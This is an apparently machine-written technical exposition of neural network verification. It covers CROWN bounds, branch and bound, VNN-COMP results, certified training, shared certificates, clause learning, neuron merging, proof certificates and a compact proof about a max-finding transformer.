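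Solving a linear program takes a lot of computation when the network is large, and, as *Fast and Complete* (2020) notes, it first requires a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. CROWN, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), takes much less computation. It bounds each unstable neuron with only two lines, the sloping side of the triangle above and z = αt below, where α is any number from 0 to 1. To bound the output from above, CROWN starts at the output and replaces each neuron with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and its lower line if its coefficient is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain. The result is a single linear function of the inputs, whose maximum over a box takes one line of arithmetic to compute.

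For h this gives

h ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − ½).

With α = 0 the bound is 1, no better than the interval bound. With α = ½ the x cancels and the bound is ¾, the same as the triangle's. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can tune the slopes by trial and error. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adds one more adjustable number for each neuron the proof has split on, and proves that the best settings give exactly the linear program's bound, as long as the ranges of the hidden neurons stay fixed. DeepPoly, which Wang and colleagues list together with CROWN, produces bounds of the same kind.

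| Method | Bound on h from one case | Cases needed to prove h ≤ 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, halving the inputs | 1 | 10 |
| Triangles, or lines with tuned slopes | 0.75 | 2 |
| One case per activation pattern | – | 3 |

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound, which began in the 1960s as a general optimisation method, chooses the splits as it runs. We write the property so that it holds when some number, such as the margin, is positive. The algorithm keeps a list of input sets that it has not dealt with yet, which at first contains only the full set.

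1. Take a set from the list and compute a lower bound on the margin over it.
2. If the bound is positive, the set is a finished case.
3. If not, run the network on one or more inputs from the set. If the margin is negative on any of them, stop, because the property is false.
4. Otherwise split the set in two and put both halves on the list.

When the list is empty, the property holds everywhere. The splits form a tree, and its leaves are the cases of the finished proof. Someone checking the proof needs only the leaves and the fact that each split covers both possibilities, not the failed bounds higher up. A tree with n leaves has n − 1 splits, so a search can examine as many as 2n − 1 sets to produce a proof with n cases.

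Bunel and colleagues showed in 2017 that several verifiers that looked unrelated were all versions of branch and bound. They differed in which set they took next, how they split it and how they computed the bound.

A verifier can split on an input, for example at x₁ = 0.5, or on an unstable neuron, with one case for each of its states. Input splits narrow the ranges of all neurons and work well when there are few inputs. An image classifier may have thousands, and cutting each of 3,072 inputs in half once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) found that input splits often failed on image networks, and they developed a rule that chooses which neuron to split on by estimating how much each possible split would improve the bound. On one set of image-classification problems, switching from an older rule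 to a newer one reduced the average number of branches Wang and colleagues' verifier examined per problem from 510,000 to 208,000.

Splitting on neurons must end because there are finitely many of them. Once none is unstable, a linear program gives the exact answer. CROWN's original bounds don't guarantee an exact answer, because they ignore the inequalities that the splits impose on the inputs. The search may then reach a combination of neuron states that no input produces and be unable to rule it out. The extra numbers in Wang and colleagues' method solve this problem.

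Input splits have an advantage for claims about average performance, because proving them requires the probability of each case. If the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its sides. A set defined by neuron states has an irregular shape, and its probability is usually much harder to compute. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) adapts branch and bound to claims about probabilities.

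A bound that is too weak to prove a property on a whole set may still prove it on part of the set. Suppose x lies in [0, 1] and the margin is at least 2x − 1. This bound falls to −1 at x = 0, so the case is unfinished, but the bound is positive for every x above ½, which proves the property there. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) cuts away such parts before splitting again. On a benchmark from the control of physical systems, this reduced the number of sets examined from 142 million to 5.3 million.

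### Many loose cases or a few tight ones

A proof that uses a tighter relaxation needs fewer cases, but each case takes more computation. Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on 100 robustness problems for a small image classifier, with a limit of one hour per problem. A verifier that solved linear programs examined about 1,000 branches per problem, took 2,368 seconds on average and ran out of time on 36% of the problems. Their own verifier examined 208,000 branches in 118 seconds and ran out of time on 3%.

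Part of that gap comes from hardware, since the older verifier ran on ordinary processors and the newer one on a GPU. A fairer comparison in the same experiment is with a GPU verifier that uses a tighter relaxation than the triangle. That verifier examined 12,000 branches in 382 seconds, while Wang and colleagues' verifier, with the same rule for choosing splits, examined 510,000 in 226 seconds. Running time is only a rough guide to proof length, because a GPU does far more arithmetic per second when it can handle many small problems at once.

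The advantage of branching is even clearer against semidefinite programming, a type of relaxation that is usually tighter than linear ones but takes far more computation. For one handwritten-digit classifier, CROWN without splits proved robustness for 1% of the test images, taking a tenth of a second per image. The semidefinite method proved 43.4% and took over 20 hours per image. Branch and bound with Wang and colleagues' bounds proved 70.5% and took 21 seconds per image. Zhou and colleagues later reached 76%. At most 76.5% of the images can be proved robust, because the network misclassifies the others or is fooled by known altered versions of them.

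A proof with fewer cases can take more work, even within one verifier. On a benchmark of networks that do jobs inside computer systems, such as looking up database entries, the stronger of Zhou and colleagues' two ways of cutting reduced the number of sets from 4.4 million to 2.1 million. But the total time rose from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds, because the extra work on each set took more time than it saved.

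### Smooth functions and attention

Any function that lies between two straight lines on a given range can replace ReLU in this method. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), curves upwards for negative t and downwards for positive t. On a range where it curves only one way, Zhang and colleagues bound it with a chord on one side and a tangent on the other. On a range that includes both, they use tangents that pass through an endpoint of the curve.

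A smooth activation function has no on and off states, but a verifier can split the range of a neuron's input t at any point s into t ≤ s and t ≥ s. Halving a short range cuts the gap between chord and curve to about a quarter. No finite number of splits makes the relaxation exact, so a search may never prove a property that holds with zero margin. If the margin is above some fixed positive number for every input, finitely many cases are enough.

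Attention also multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. If p lies in [a, b] and q lies in [c, d], then (p − a)(q − c) is never negative, which rearranges to

pq ≥ cp + aq − ac.

The right-hand side is linear in p and q, and the other corners of the rectangle give three similar inequalities. The gap between these bounds and the true product can be as large as (b − a)(d − c)/4, which is small when both ranges are narrow but grows quickly as both widen. Softmax adds exponentials and a division, each with its own relaxation, and their errors carry into the next layer.

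Verified transformers have therefore stayed small. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark with two transformers that classify small images. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, about 70,000 parameters, and an accuracy of around 60%. The task is to prove that the classification stays the same when every colour value changes by at most 1/255 of its full scale. The benchmark's designers left out most images with known counterexamples and those that a simple bound could already verify. Zhou and colleagues proved 61% of the remaining problems with their cutting step and 59% without it, and the step halved the time taken.

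### From Reluplex to VNN-COMP

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked all 45 ACAS Xu networks. Each has 300 neurons, which they reported was ten times the size of any network verified by earlier methods. Reluplex searches for a counterexample with a modified simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It lets a candidate counterexample temporarily break some of the ReLU rules, repairs them one at a time, and splits on a neuron only after repairing that neuron's rule five times. Often, after it had split on about 10% of the neurons, all the others were stable.

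One property is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four, after 1.5 million splits and about 110 hours in total. Another property, about an aircraft straight ahead, took 24,000 splits for 42 networks, or about 570 per network. Both counts are far smaller than the 2³⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns.

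Zhou and colleagues have since proved 139 ACAS Xu properties in a total of under three minutes on a GPU. Their cutting step reduced the number of sets examined across the whole benchmark from 7.2 million to 1.5 million. Larger sets of inputs can still require much larger searches. The same method examined 1.1 billion sets in about 22 hours to prove that a network steers a simulated drone stably over a wide range of states.

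VNN-COMP, an annual competition, compares verifiers on shared problems and comparable hardware. In 2025 it used 25 benchmarks, with networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,493 properties in the main track and found counterexamples to 1,082 others. Kaulen and colleagues report that the best tools are converging on the same design, which combines linear bounds computed on a GPU with branch and bound.

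How much a proof can cover depends on both the network and the input region, so the largest network in a benchmark is not necessarily the hardest to verify. In practice, large networks come with small regions. The network with 138 million parameters classifies photographs, and in some of its problems only one pixel can change, so most neurons may never come close to switching. In another benchmark, safety guarantees must hold over every state of a control system, but the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

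The competition also shows why a separate check of the finished proof is useful. Three of the seven tools gave wrong answers or claimed a counterexample without supplying a valid one. One of the three relies on sampling and doesn't attempt rigorous proofs, but the other two do. The organisers found that, because of rounding, some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another.

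### Training networks to be easy to verify

Training can also reduce the number of cases a proof needs. A neuron is unstable when the centre of its interval is less than one radius from zero, so training that keeps the radii small leaves fewer unstable neurons. Gowal and colleagues describe earlier work by Xiao and colleagues that penalised unstable neurons directly, so that an exact verifier would need fewer splits.

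Gowal and colleagues train networks on the interval bounds. They propagate a box around each training image through the network, then combine the lowest possible score of the right class with the highest scores of all the others. They train the network to do well on both this worst case and the original image. They start with boxes of zero size and enlarge them slowly, because training is unstable otherwise.

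After such training, plain intervals are often nearly as good as an exact verifier. For handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, intervals gave an upper bound of 8.21% on the error rate, and a solver that could split on neurons lowered it to 8.05%. So almost all the provable images needed only one case. On a dataset of small colour photographs, with changes of up to 2/255, the two bounds were further apart, at 55.88% and 49.98%.

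The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the task. For digits and changes of up to 0.1, the error on unaltered images rose from 0.65% to 1.06%. On a reduced-size version of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it rose from 48.84% to 84.04%. The proved accuracy under changes of up to 1/255 was only about 6%, though still well above the 0.1% of random guessing. Accuracy probably falls because small radii require small weights, which make it harder for a network to tell similar images apart. These results date from 2018, but they show that a short proof may require a less accurate network.

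### One region for each data point

A robustness problem in VNN-COMP usually consists of one image and a radius, so a benchmark with 100 images contains 100 separate problems. If a small colour image has 3,072 values and each can stay the same or go up or down by one step, a proof covers about 3³⁰⁷² images. Even a proof with a million cases is far shorter than running the network on all of them. But the proof applies only to inputs near that image, so the next image in the benchmark needs its own proof.

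Using larger boxes that each contain several data points may not help, because the property may be false in them. A box that contains two photographs of a cat also contains a vast number of images that show nothing recognisable, and perhaps some that show a dog. Even where the property is true, wider ranges make more neurons unstable, and proofs slow down as regions grow. Katz and colleagues found that a proof around one input of an ACAS Xu network took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01, about 22 minutes for 0.05, and four hours for 0.1. They also tried to prove robustness around all inputs at once, by comparing two copies of the network side by side, but succeeded only for small networks.

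Text has the same difficulty. One benchmark in the 2025 competition turns sentences into vectors of 30 numbers and draws a box around the vectors for each sentence's rewordings. The verifier must prove that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The benchmark has 1,080 of these problems, each with its own box, and nothing proved about one sentence carries over to another.

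Propagating a small region around each data point separately has a serious limitation as a way to prove average accuracy on a dataset, because the length of the proof grows in proportion to the number of data points. Even plain intervals, the bound that takes the least computation, need about two runs of the network per data point, while measuring the accuracy directly takes one. Gross told Filan that this approach "saves you nothing", since every data point still has to go through the network. The regions do add a guarantee about nearby inputs.

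## Reusing one piece of a proof for many inputs

The regions around different images can come together as they pass through the network. Two handwritten 7s differ in many pixels, but a network that recognises both has to treat them alike by its last layer. One argument can cover both images from the layer where it starts to do so.

Suppose a network computes g(h(x)), where h stands for the early layers and g for the rest. If h takes only k different values, g needs only k cases, however many inputs there are. Trained networks rarely produce exactly equal values, but it is enough if the values of h lie in k small sets. A proof then needs

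- a bound on g for each set, valid at every point in it, and
- a proof that h sends each input into the set claimed for it.

If the claim is about accuracy, inputs in the same set must also share the same correct answer.

If the only way to find h's outputs is to run h on every input, the proof saves only the work for g, which is at most half the total when g and h take equal amounts of computation. A proof that is far shorter than brute force must also handle many inputs to h at once, for instance by splitting h into smaller pieces and applying the same idea to each.

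### The parity of twenty bits

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. For two bits this is the exclusive or, XOR, which takes a single ReLU neuron:

XOR(a, b) = a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1).

The ReLU gives 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, so the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) give 0, 1, 1 and 0. For 20 bits, let p₁ = x₁ and pₖ = XOR(pₖ₋₁, xₖ) for k from 2 to 20. Computing p₂₀ takes 19 XOR steps. The claim to prove is that p₂₀ is always the parity of the input.

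Suppose the proof can split into cases only by fixing input bits, and a case is finished once the output is known. Fixing 19 of the 20 bits is not enough, because flipping the remaining bit still flips the output. Each case therefore contains a single input, so this is the brute-force proof, with 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cases.

We can instead prove a lemma for each step, stating that if pₖ₋₁ and xₖ are bits, then pₖ is a bit that equals 1 exactly when they differ. Each lemma has four cases, so all 19 need 4 × 19 = 76. Applied in order, the lemmas show that p₂ is the parity of the first two bits, p₃ that of the first three, and so on up to p₂₀. Each of the 76 cases covers 262,144 inputs, and each input belongs to 19 cases, one for every step. This works because the first k bits, which have 2ᵏ possible settings, affect the later steps only through pₖ, which has two values.

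Counting activation patterns gives a number in between. A neuron is on only if both bits entering its step are 1. When it is on, the step outputs 0, so the next neuron must be off. There are 10,946 ways to set 19 neurons with no two neighbours both on.

| What defines the cases | Cases for 20 bits | Effect of one more bit |
|---|---|---|
| Input bits | 1,048,576 | doubles the number |
| Activation patterns | 10,946 | multiplies it by about 1.6 |
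| A lemma for each XOR step | 76 | adds 4 |

The network and the claim are the same in all three rows. The number of cases depends on where the proof splits and whether it can reuse earlier results.

The argument also works when the weights are imperfect. Suppose each step adds an error of at most 0.02, so pₖ lies in a small interval around 0 or 1. The XOR formula never enlarges an error in pₖ₋₁, so the total error after 19 steps is at most 19 × 0.02 = 0.38. This is less than 0.5, so rounding p₂₀ still gives the right answer. The proof still has 76 cases, but each now needs a bound instead of a single calculation.

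### Trees and lemmas

Logicians have studied how much lemmas can shorten proofs in resolution, a simple proof system for showing that the clauses in a list cannot all be true. A clause is a list of alternatives, such as "x or not y". From "A or x" and "B or not x", resolution derives "A or B". A proof ends when it derives the empty clause, a contradiction. General resolution can use a derived clause any number of times, but a tree-like proof has to derive it again for each use. A tree of case splits like those of branch and bound corresponds to a tree-like proof.

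In *Near-Optimal Separation of Treelike and General Resolution*, Ben-Sasson, Impagliazzo and Wigderson (2000) constructed contradictions of size n that general resolution can refute in O(n) steps. Every tree-like proof of the same contradictions takes exp(Ω(n/log n)) steps, which is almost exponential. This gap is nearly as wide as possible, because they also showed that if the shortest general proof has size S, some tree-like proof has size at most exp(O(S·log log S / log S)).

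This result is stronger than the parity example, where a tree does badly only because it is restricted to splitting on input bits. Suppose p₂₀ is wrong, and let the tree split on p₁₀ and the true parity of the first ten bits. If the two agree, the mistake is in the second half of the chain, and if they differ, it is in the first half. Each of the four outcomes leaves a chain half as long, so the number of cases grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. For the contradictions of Ben-Sasson and colleagues, no choice of splits helps a tree in this way. But they constructed these formulas to prove the theorem, so it doesn't show how often problems about real networks are like them.

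### Certificates shared between regions

Suppose an attacker can change the pixels in any one 2 × 2 square of a 28 × 28 image. The square has 729 possible positions, and verifiers normally prove robustness for each one separately. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, noticed that by the middle layers, the ranges of neuron values computed for one position often contain those computed for another.

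Their method places a template at some layer. A template is a box of neuron values for which the verifier has already proved that the remaining layers give the right class. For each position of the square, the verifier propagates the region to that layer and checks whether every neuron's range lies inside the template. If so, the proof for that position is finished. Otherwise, the verifier continues through the remaining layers as usual, so a failed check doesn't make the position harder to prove.

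To make a template, Fischer and colleagues let every pixel change slightly and search for the largest change that the verifier can still prove harmless. They take the resulting ranges at the chosen layer and rescale them to the largest box that still passes verification. A repainted square can turn black pixels white, so its region does not lie inside the region of slight changes at the input. But in a digit classifier with five layers, the ranges for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel contained 61% of the sampled square regions after the first layer and 83% after the fifth. Fischer and colleagues suggest that containment becomes more common in later layers because ranges become looser with every layer, which makes it easier for one to contain another, and because networks gradually replace pixel values with higher-level properties that similar images share.

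In a network with seven layers of 200 neurons, one template per image, placed at the second and third layers, matched 94.1% of the positions. The verifier could prove 97.0% in all. The time per image fell from 2.14 seconds without templates to 1.11 seconds. Four templates per image matched slightly more positions, 95.0%, but increased the time to 3.49 seconds. For small colour photographs, a template matched only about a third of the positions. The overall speedup was between 1.2 and 2 times for repainted squares, and between 1.6 and 2.9 times for small rotations combined with changes in contrast and brightness.

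The work on the layers before the template limits the speedup. If all L layers take equal work and the template comes after layer k, the speedup is at most L/k, even when every region matches. For a template after the second of seven layers, the limit is 3.5. Templates at later layers match more regions but save less work per match, as Gopinath and colleagues found with patterns of neuron states.

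For some networks, proofs for different inputs can share very little, and *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) explains why. If a template contains a region's ranges, every neuron that is unstable for the region is also unstable in the template. A template for many regions therefore includes the unstable neurons of all of them. When different regions make different neurons unstable, the template has so many unstable neurons that the bound on the remaining layers becomes too loose to prove anything.

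Das and colleagues ran 750,000 robustness problems on each of several networks. Sharing generally worked well for networks trained to be provably robust. For a conventionally trained photograph classifier, no regions matched, and looking for matches slowed the verifier by about 10%. Their tool, FastCert, tests 200 sample regions per image to determine where to put templates and whether to use any. On one digit network, templates at the usual layers matched 0.5% of the regions and slowed verification. Templates at the layers FastCert selected matched 88.7% and made verification 1.17 times as fast as using no templates. On average, FastCert's layers made verification only 1.13 times as fast as the usual layers did.

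A template can also be used for more than one image. Fischer and colleagues describe a way to build templates from clusters of training images and use them on new images. Each new image has to go through the layers before the template, so a proof of average accuracy would still grow with the number of images, but more slowly.

### Clauses learned from closed branches

Branch and bound closes a branch when it has shown that no counterexample can lie there. It often closes distant branches for the same reason, but has to work it out again each time. Clause learning, a technique from solvers for logical formulas, records the reason so the search can reuse it.

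Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, give a small example. Three inputs lie between 0 and 1, two neurons compute

v₁ = ReLU(i₁ − i₂), v₂ = ReLU(2i₂ + i₃),

and the output is v₂ − v₁. Could the output be −2 or lower? If v₁ is on, the output is at least (2i₂ + i₃) − (i₁ − i₂) = 3i₂ + i₃ − i₁, which is never below −1. So no counterexample has v₁ on. The argument doesn't use the state of v₂, so the conclusion holds whether v₂ is on or off.

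In a large network, the search may have fixed the states of fifty neurons by the time it closes a branch, even though the reason for closing it involves only three of them. The learned clause rules out that combination of three states, so it closes every other branch that contains the combination, whatever the states of the other 47 neurons. PICID, the verifier that Isac and colleagues built, finds the relevant neurons by working backwards through the proof that closed the branch and keeping only the splits that proof used. A clause learned this way is a reusable lemma, so the finished proof no longer has to be a tree.

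Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, introduced NeuralSAT, a verifier that combines clause learning with relaxations. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes the loop NeuralSAT runs. It fixes a neuron's state, derives what follows, and checks whether the relaxation still allows a counterexample. If not, it analyses the conflict, learns a clause and backtracks. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepCDCL*, learned and managed clauses asynchronously to save time, and report significant speedups in most of their tests on ACAS Xu and handwritten digits.

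PICID extends an older verifier, Marabou. On four benchmarks, it proved properties 2.3 to 5 times as fast on average as a version of Marabou that produces proofs in the same format. Clause learning may not account for the whole speedup, because PICID also selects splits differently.

Clauses can sometimes be reused from one problem to another. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, prove that a clause remains valid if the new problem adds no allowed inputs or bad outputs to those of the old one. For example, to find the largest radius at which a classification is stable, a verifier tries balls of many radii around the same image. A clause learned for one ball holds in every smaller ball with the same centre but may fail in a larger one.

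Reusing clauses in this way cut the average time for such a search from 316 to 234 seconds. It cut the time from 84 to 44 seconds on problems from a spacecraft-docking controller, where the verifier kept halving the input region. Most clauses never helped; in the radius searches, the verifier recorded 107 per image on average, and inherited clauses led to only about eight deductions. Under this rule, the saving usually stops at a single image because balls around two different images do not contain each other. A clause is guaranteed to hold in both balls only if the verifier learned it on a region that includes both.

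### Merging neurons and splitting them again

We can also simplify the network before dividing the inputs. Suppose we want to prove that a network's output never exceeds some limit. If a smaller network gives an output at least as large for every input, we only need to prove the limit for the smaller one. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) builds such networks by merging neurons.

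One step in their example starts with

8·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 4·ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂),

where x₁ and x₂ are not negative. The merged neuron takes the larger of the two weights for each input, and its outgoing weight is the sum 8 + 4. This gives 12·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂), which is never smaller than the original because 4x₁ − x₂ is never smaller than 2x₁ − 3x₂.

If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the merged version reaches its maximum of 48 at (1, 0), which proves that the original never exceeds 50. It doesn't prove a limit of 45, because (1, 0) appears to be a counterexample. The original gives 40 on that input, so the counterexample is false and the merge was too coarse.

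Elboher and colleagues then split a merged neuron and try again. They choose which neuron to split by looking for large differences between the merged and original networks, both in the weights and in the neuron values that the false counterexample produces. The process must end because enough splits restore the original network.

Taking the larger weight is safe only if raising the neuron's value raises the output. Elboher and colleagues therefore first rewrite the network so that raising any given neuron's value either always raises the output or always lowers it. They then merge only neurons that have the same effect on the output and the same sign of outgoing weights. The rewriting can make the network up to four times as large, but merging as much as possible then leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer.

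Elboher and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu with Marabou as the verifier. Starting from the most heavily merged network almost always worked better than starting from a less merged one, even though it led to more false counterexamples. The networks on which Marabou finally settled a property had 269 neurons on average, compared with 310 in the original, counting inputs and outputs. This is only 13% fewer, but each additional neuron can double the number of cases in the worst case. They report that the method was significantly faster than plain Marabou in most tests.

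Originally, the verifier had to start over after each refinement. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) instead keeps information learned on a merged network and uses it in the search on the refined network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) combines merging with checkable proofs. Such a proof must show both that the merged network has the property and that its outputs cover those of the original.

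### How large the certificates are

In a proof from Marabou, the certificate for a case is a list of multipliers. Multiplying the network's equations by them and adding the results gives an equation that contradicts the known ranges. For instance, the equation may require a sum to equal 0 when the ranges keep it at or below −1. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains that a checker mainly has to go through the tree of cases and do this arithmetic. It also notes that guaranteeing certificates of polynomial size for every true property would settle a major open question in complexity theory.

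Marabou also stores lemmas about the ranges of single neurons, each with its own multipliers. Isac and colleagues pruned these lemmas in their work on proof minimisation. For ACAS Xu, the pruning cut an average proof from 302,021 lists of multipliers to 52,890. To find unnecessary lemmas, they trace which ones each contradiction depends on, and then look for slack. For example, suppose a contradiction comes from a sum that must be 0 but can be at most −2. If a lemma contributes 1 to that margin, the sum is still at most −1 without it, so the proof can drop the lemma.

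Dependency tracing alone also stopped the verifier from running out of memory, which it had done on 57 of 180 problems, and raised the number of properties it proved from 82 to 107.

Marabou's lemmas apply only below the branching point where it derived them, while PICID's learned clauses can apply in other parts of the tree. This difference shows in how long their proofs take to check. On ACAS Xu problems that every tested verifier solved, checking took 395 seconds on average for Marabou's proofs and 114 for PICID's. When PICID divided each problem among parallel workers that did not exchange clauses, checking its proofs took 288 seconds on average. Isac and colleagues suspect the increase occurred because the workers produced their parts of the proof independently.

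A compact proof file can take a long time to check. On the same problems, NeuralSAT took 49 seconds to find a proof, compared with 226 for PICID, but checking NeuralSAT's proofs took 731 seconds. They record fewer details, so the checker has to solve optimisation problems to work out the missing ones.

The checker also has to be trustworthy. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's own checker uses rounded arithmetic, and recommends checkers that can be proved correct. PICID writes its proofs in a standard format for an independent checker with exact arithmetic. In one test, PICID wrongly reported that a property held. Some steps in the proof were marked as unproved, and these showed which cases might contain the error.

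## Grouping inputs by the tokens that decide the answer

Templates, learned clauses and merged neurons don't require knowing what the network computes, but the proofs that Gross and colleagues wrote for their maximum-finding transformer start from that knowledge. The answer should depend only on the largest number in the input, so a proof might group inputs by that number and treat the others as a disturbance. This is difficult because every attention weight depends on all the numbers.

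### How the network finds the largest number

The network has one layer with one attention head. Its input is four tokens, each a number from 0 to 63, and it gives its answer at the last position. Gross and colleagues call the last token the query token, because the network uses it to score all four tokens for attention. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16,777,216 possible inputs. The copies average 99.92% accuracy over all inputs.

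With only one layer, the computation comes down to three tables of 64 × 64 numbers, which one gets by multiplying out the weight matrices:

- The QK circuit gives the attention score a(q, t) of each token t when the query token is q.
- The OV circuit gives the amount OV(t, r) that full attention to t adds to the logit of each possible answer r.
- The direct path bypasses attention and gives the amount D(q, r) that the query token adds to the logit of r.

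Softmax turns the four scores into weights w₁, …, w₄, and the logit of r is

w₁·OV(t₁, r) + … + w₄·OV(t₄, r) + D(q, r).

A token's position also makes a small difference to its score and to what attention copies from it.

In the trained networks, the score rises by about 1.24 when t rises by 1, almost regardless of q. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so raising t by 1 multiplies the token's weight by about 3.4. The number 40 gets 90% of the attention in the input (38, 40, 35, 37) but only 53% in (39, 40, 39, 39).

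The network attends mostly to the largest number, and the OV circuit mostly copies the number attended to. On average, full attention to a token t raises the logit of t by about 22 more than the logit of another answer, while the entries of the direct path are only about 2.5 in size. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only around 0.01% of inputs consist entirely of numbers that small.

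The order of the numbers hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent part of the scores to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. A proof can't rely on this kind of test, because a change that is harmless on average may still matter for some inputs. A proof has to assume the worst possible value for every part of the network it doesn't analyse.

### Pure sequences

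A proof that assumes only that attention takes a weighted average gives a bound of 0%, because a weighted average can give the largest number no weight, and the network could then give any answer. A useful proof also has to take into account that the weights come from scores.

Gross and colleagues do this with pure sequences, which contain at most three distinct tokens: the largest number, the query token, and one other number smaller than the largest. For example, the input (3, 50, 17, 20) has largest number 50 and query token 20. Filling the other two positions with 3 gives the pure sequence (3, 50, 3, 20), and filling them with 17 gives (17, 50, 17, 20). If the network is right on both, it is right on (3, 50, 17, 20).

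To see why, pick any wrong answer r. Let

v(t) = OV(t, r) − OV(t, 50),

which measures how much attention to t favours r over 50, and let δ = D(20, r) − D(20, 50) be the same difference for the direct path. Write a(t) for the score a(20, t). The network prefers 50 to r when the weighted average of the v(t), plus δ, is negative:

(e^a(3)·v(3) + e^a(50)·v(50) + e^a(17)·v(17) + e^a(20)·v(20)) / (e^a(3) + e^a(50) + e^a(17) + e^a(20)) + δ < 0.

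The denominator is positive, so we can multiply by it without changing the sign. With h(t) = e^a(t)·(v(t) + δ), the condition becomes a plain sum:

h(3) + h(17) + h(50) + h(20) < 0.

For the two pure sequences, the conditions are

2·h(3) + h(50) + h(20) < 0

2·h(17) + h(50) + h(20) < 0.

Averaging these two lines gives exactly the condition for the original input. So if 50 beats r on both pure sequences, it also beats r on the original. This holds for every wrong answer r, so the network answers 50.

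The same averaging works for inputs of any length. Gross and colleagues describe the property as the convexity of softmax. The argument works in only one direction. If the network is wrong on (17, 50, 17, 20), it may still be right on (3, 50, 17, 20), but the proof can't establish that and has to count the second input as wrong too.

Positions complicate the argument slightly. Position i adds a small amount bᵢ to the score of the token there, which multiplies that token's h by e^bᵢ. The original condition is then a weighted average of the pure conditions, and the conclusion still follows. But the order of a pure sequence now matters, so (17, 50, 17, 20) and (50, 17, 17, 20) get slightly different logits. Moving the copies of 17 to positions with larger bᵢ always shifts the attention-weighted average in the same direction. The proof therefore only has to check two orders, one with the copies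 in the positions with the largest bᵢ and one with them in the positions with the smallest. The proof bounds the effect of position on copying separately, by its worst value over the four positions.

### The cubic proof

The program C, which computes the bound, goes through every combination of a largest number m, a query token q and one other number t′. For each combination and each possible number of copies of t′, it checks whether m beats every other answer even with the tokens in the worst order. It can then count the inputs on which the network is guaranteed to be right.

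When m = 50 and q = 20, one group consists of the inputs in which two of the first three numbers are smaller than 50. The 50 can go in any of three places, and there are 50 × 50 ways to fill the other two, so the group has 7,500 inputs. C tests 50 values of t′. If all of them pass, the network is right on all 7,500. If only t′ = 49 fails, C drops every input with a 49 in either of the two positions not holding the 50, and 3 × 49 × 49 = 7,203 inputs remain.

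There are at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations of m, q and t′, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. Only 87,360 of them can occur, because q can't be larger than m and t′ must be smaller than m. Counting the different numbers of copies, the proof needs about 179,000 tests for 16.8 million inputs.

The number of operations falls by much more than the number of cases, from an estimated 2⁴⁷ to 2²⁵, because C multiplies out the tables once and each test then needs only a few lookups and a softmax over four numbers. The 2⁴⁷ estimate looks too high, though. The network has about 8,300 weights, so running it on four tokens should take roughly 2¹⁶ operations, and running it on all 2²⁴ inputs roughly 2⁴⁰. Even with the lower estimate, the cubic proof is more than 30,000 times shorter than brute force.

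The average bound over the 151 networks is 95.31%. The same amount of computation would be enough to run a network on about 500 inputs, which would prove an accuracy of only 0.003%. Gross and colleagues worked out their interpretation on a single network and then ran the same program on the others. The bounds had a standard deviation of only 0.9 percentage points.

The bound is 4.6 points below the true accuracy, partly because of the limit on computation. Checking each wrong answer r for each combination of m, q and t′ would take up to 64⁴ steps, as many as there are inputs. C instead finds the worst r separately for the direct path and for each token's contribution, and adds up these worst cases even if they come from different answers. The total can therefore be worse than any logit the network produces.

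This first step away from brute force requires little understanding of the network. Gross told Filan that it's enough to know that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token, and to treat everything else as an error term. The proof doesn't use the fact that scores rise steadily with the size of the number.

### Inputs of twenty numbers

The cubic proof's advantage grows with input length. There are 64²⁰ sequences of twenty numbers, about 1.3 × 10³⁶, but still at most 262,144 combinations of m, q and t′. There can now be up to 19 copies of t′, which raises the number of tests to about 1.6 million. Gross and colleagues trained more networks on sequences of five, ten and twenty numbers, and the cubic proof took less than two minutes for each length.

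| Numbers in the input | Operations, brute force | Operations, cubic proof | Average bound, cubic proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| 5 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 94.1% |
| 10 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 91.4% |
| 20 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 88.4% |

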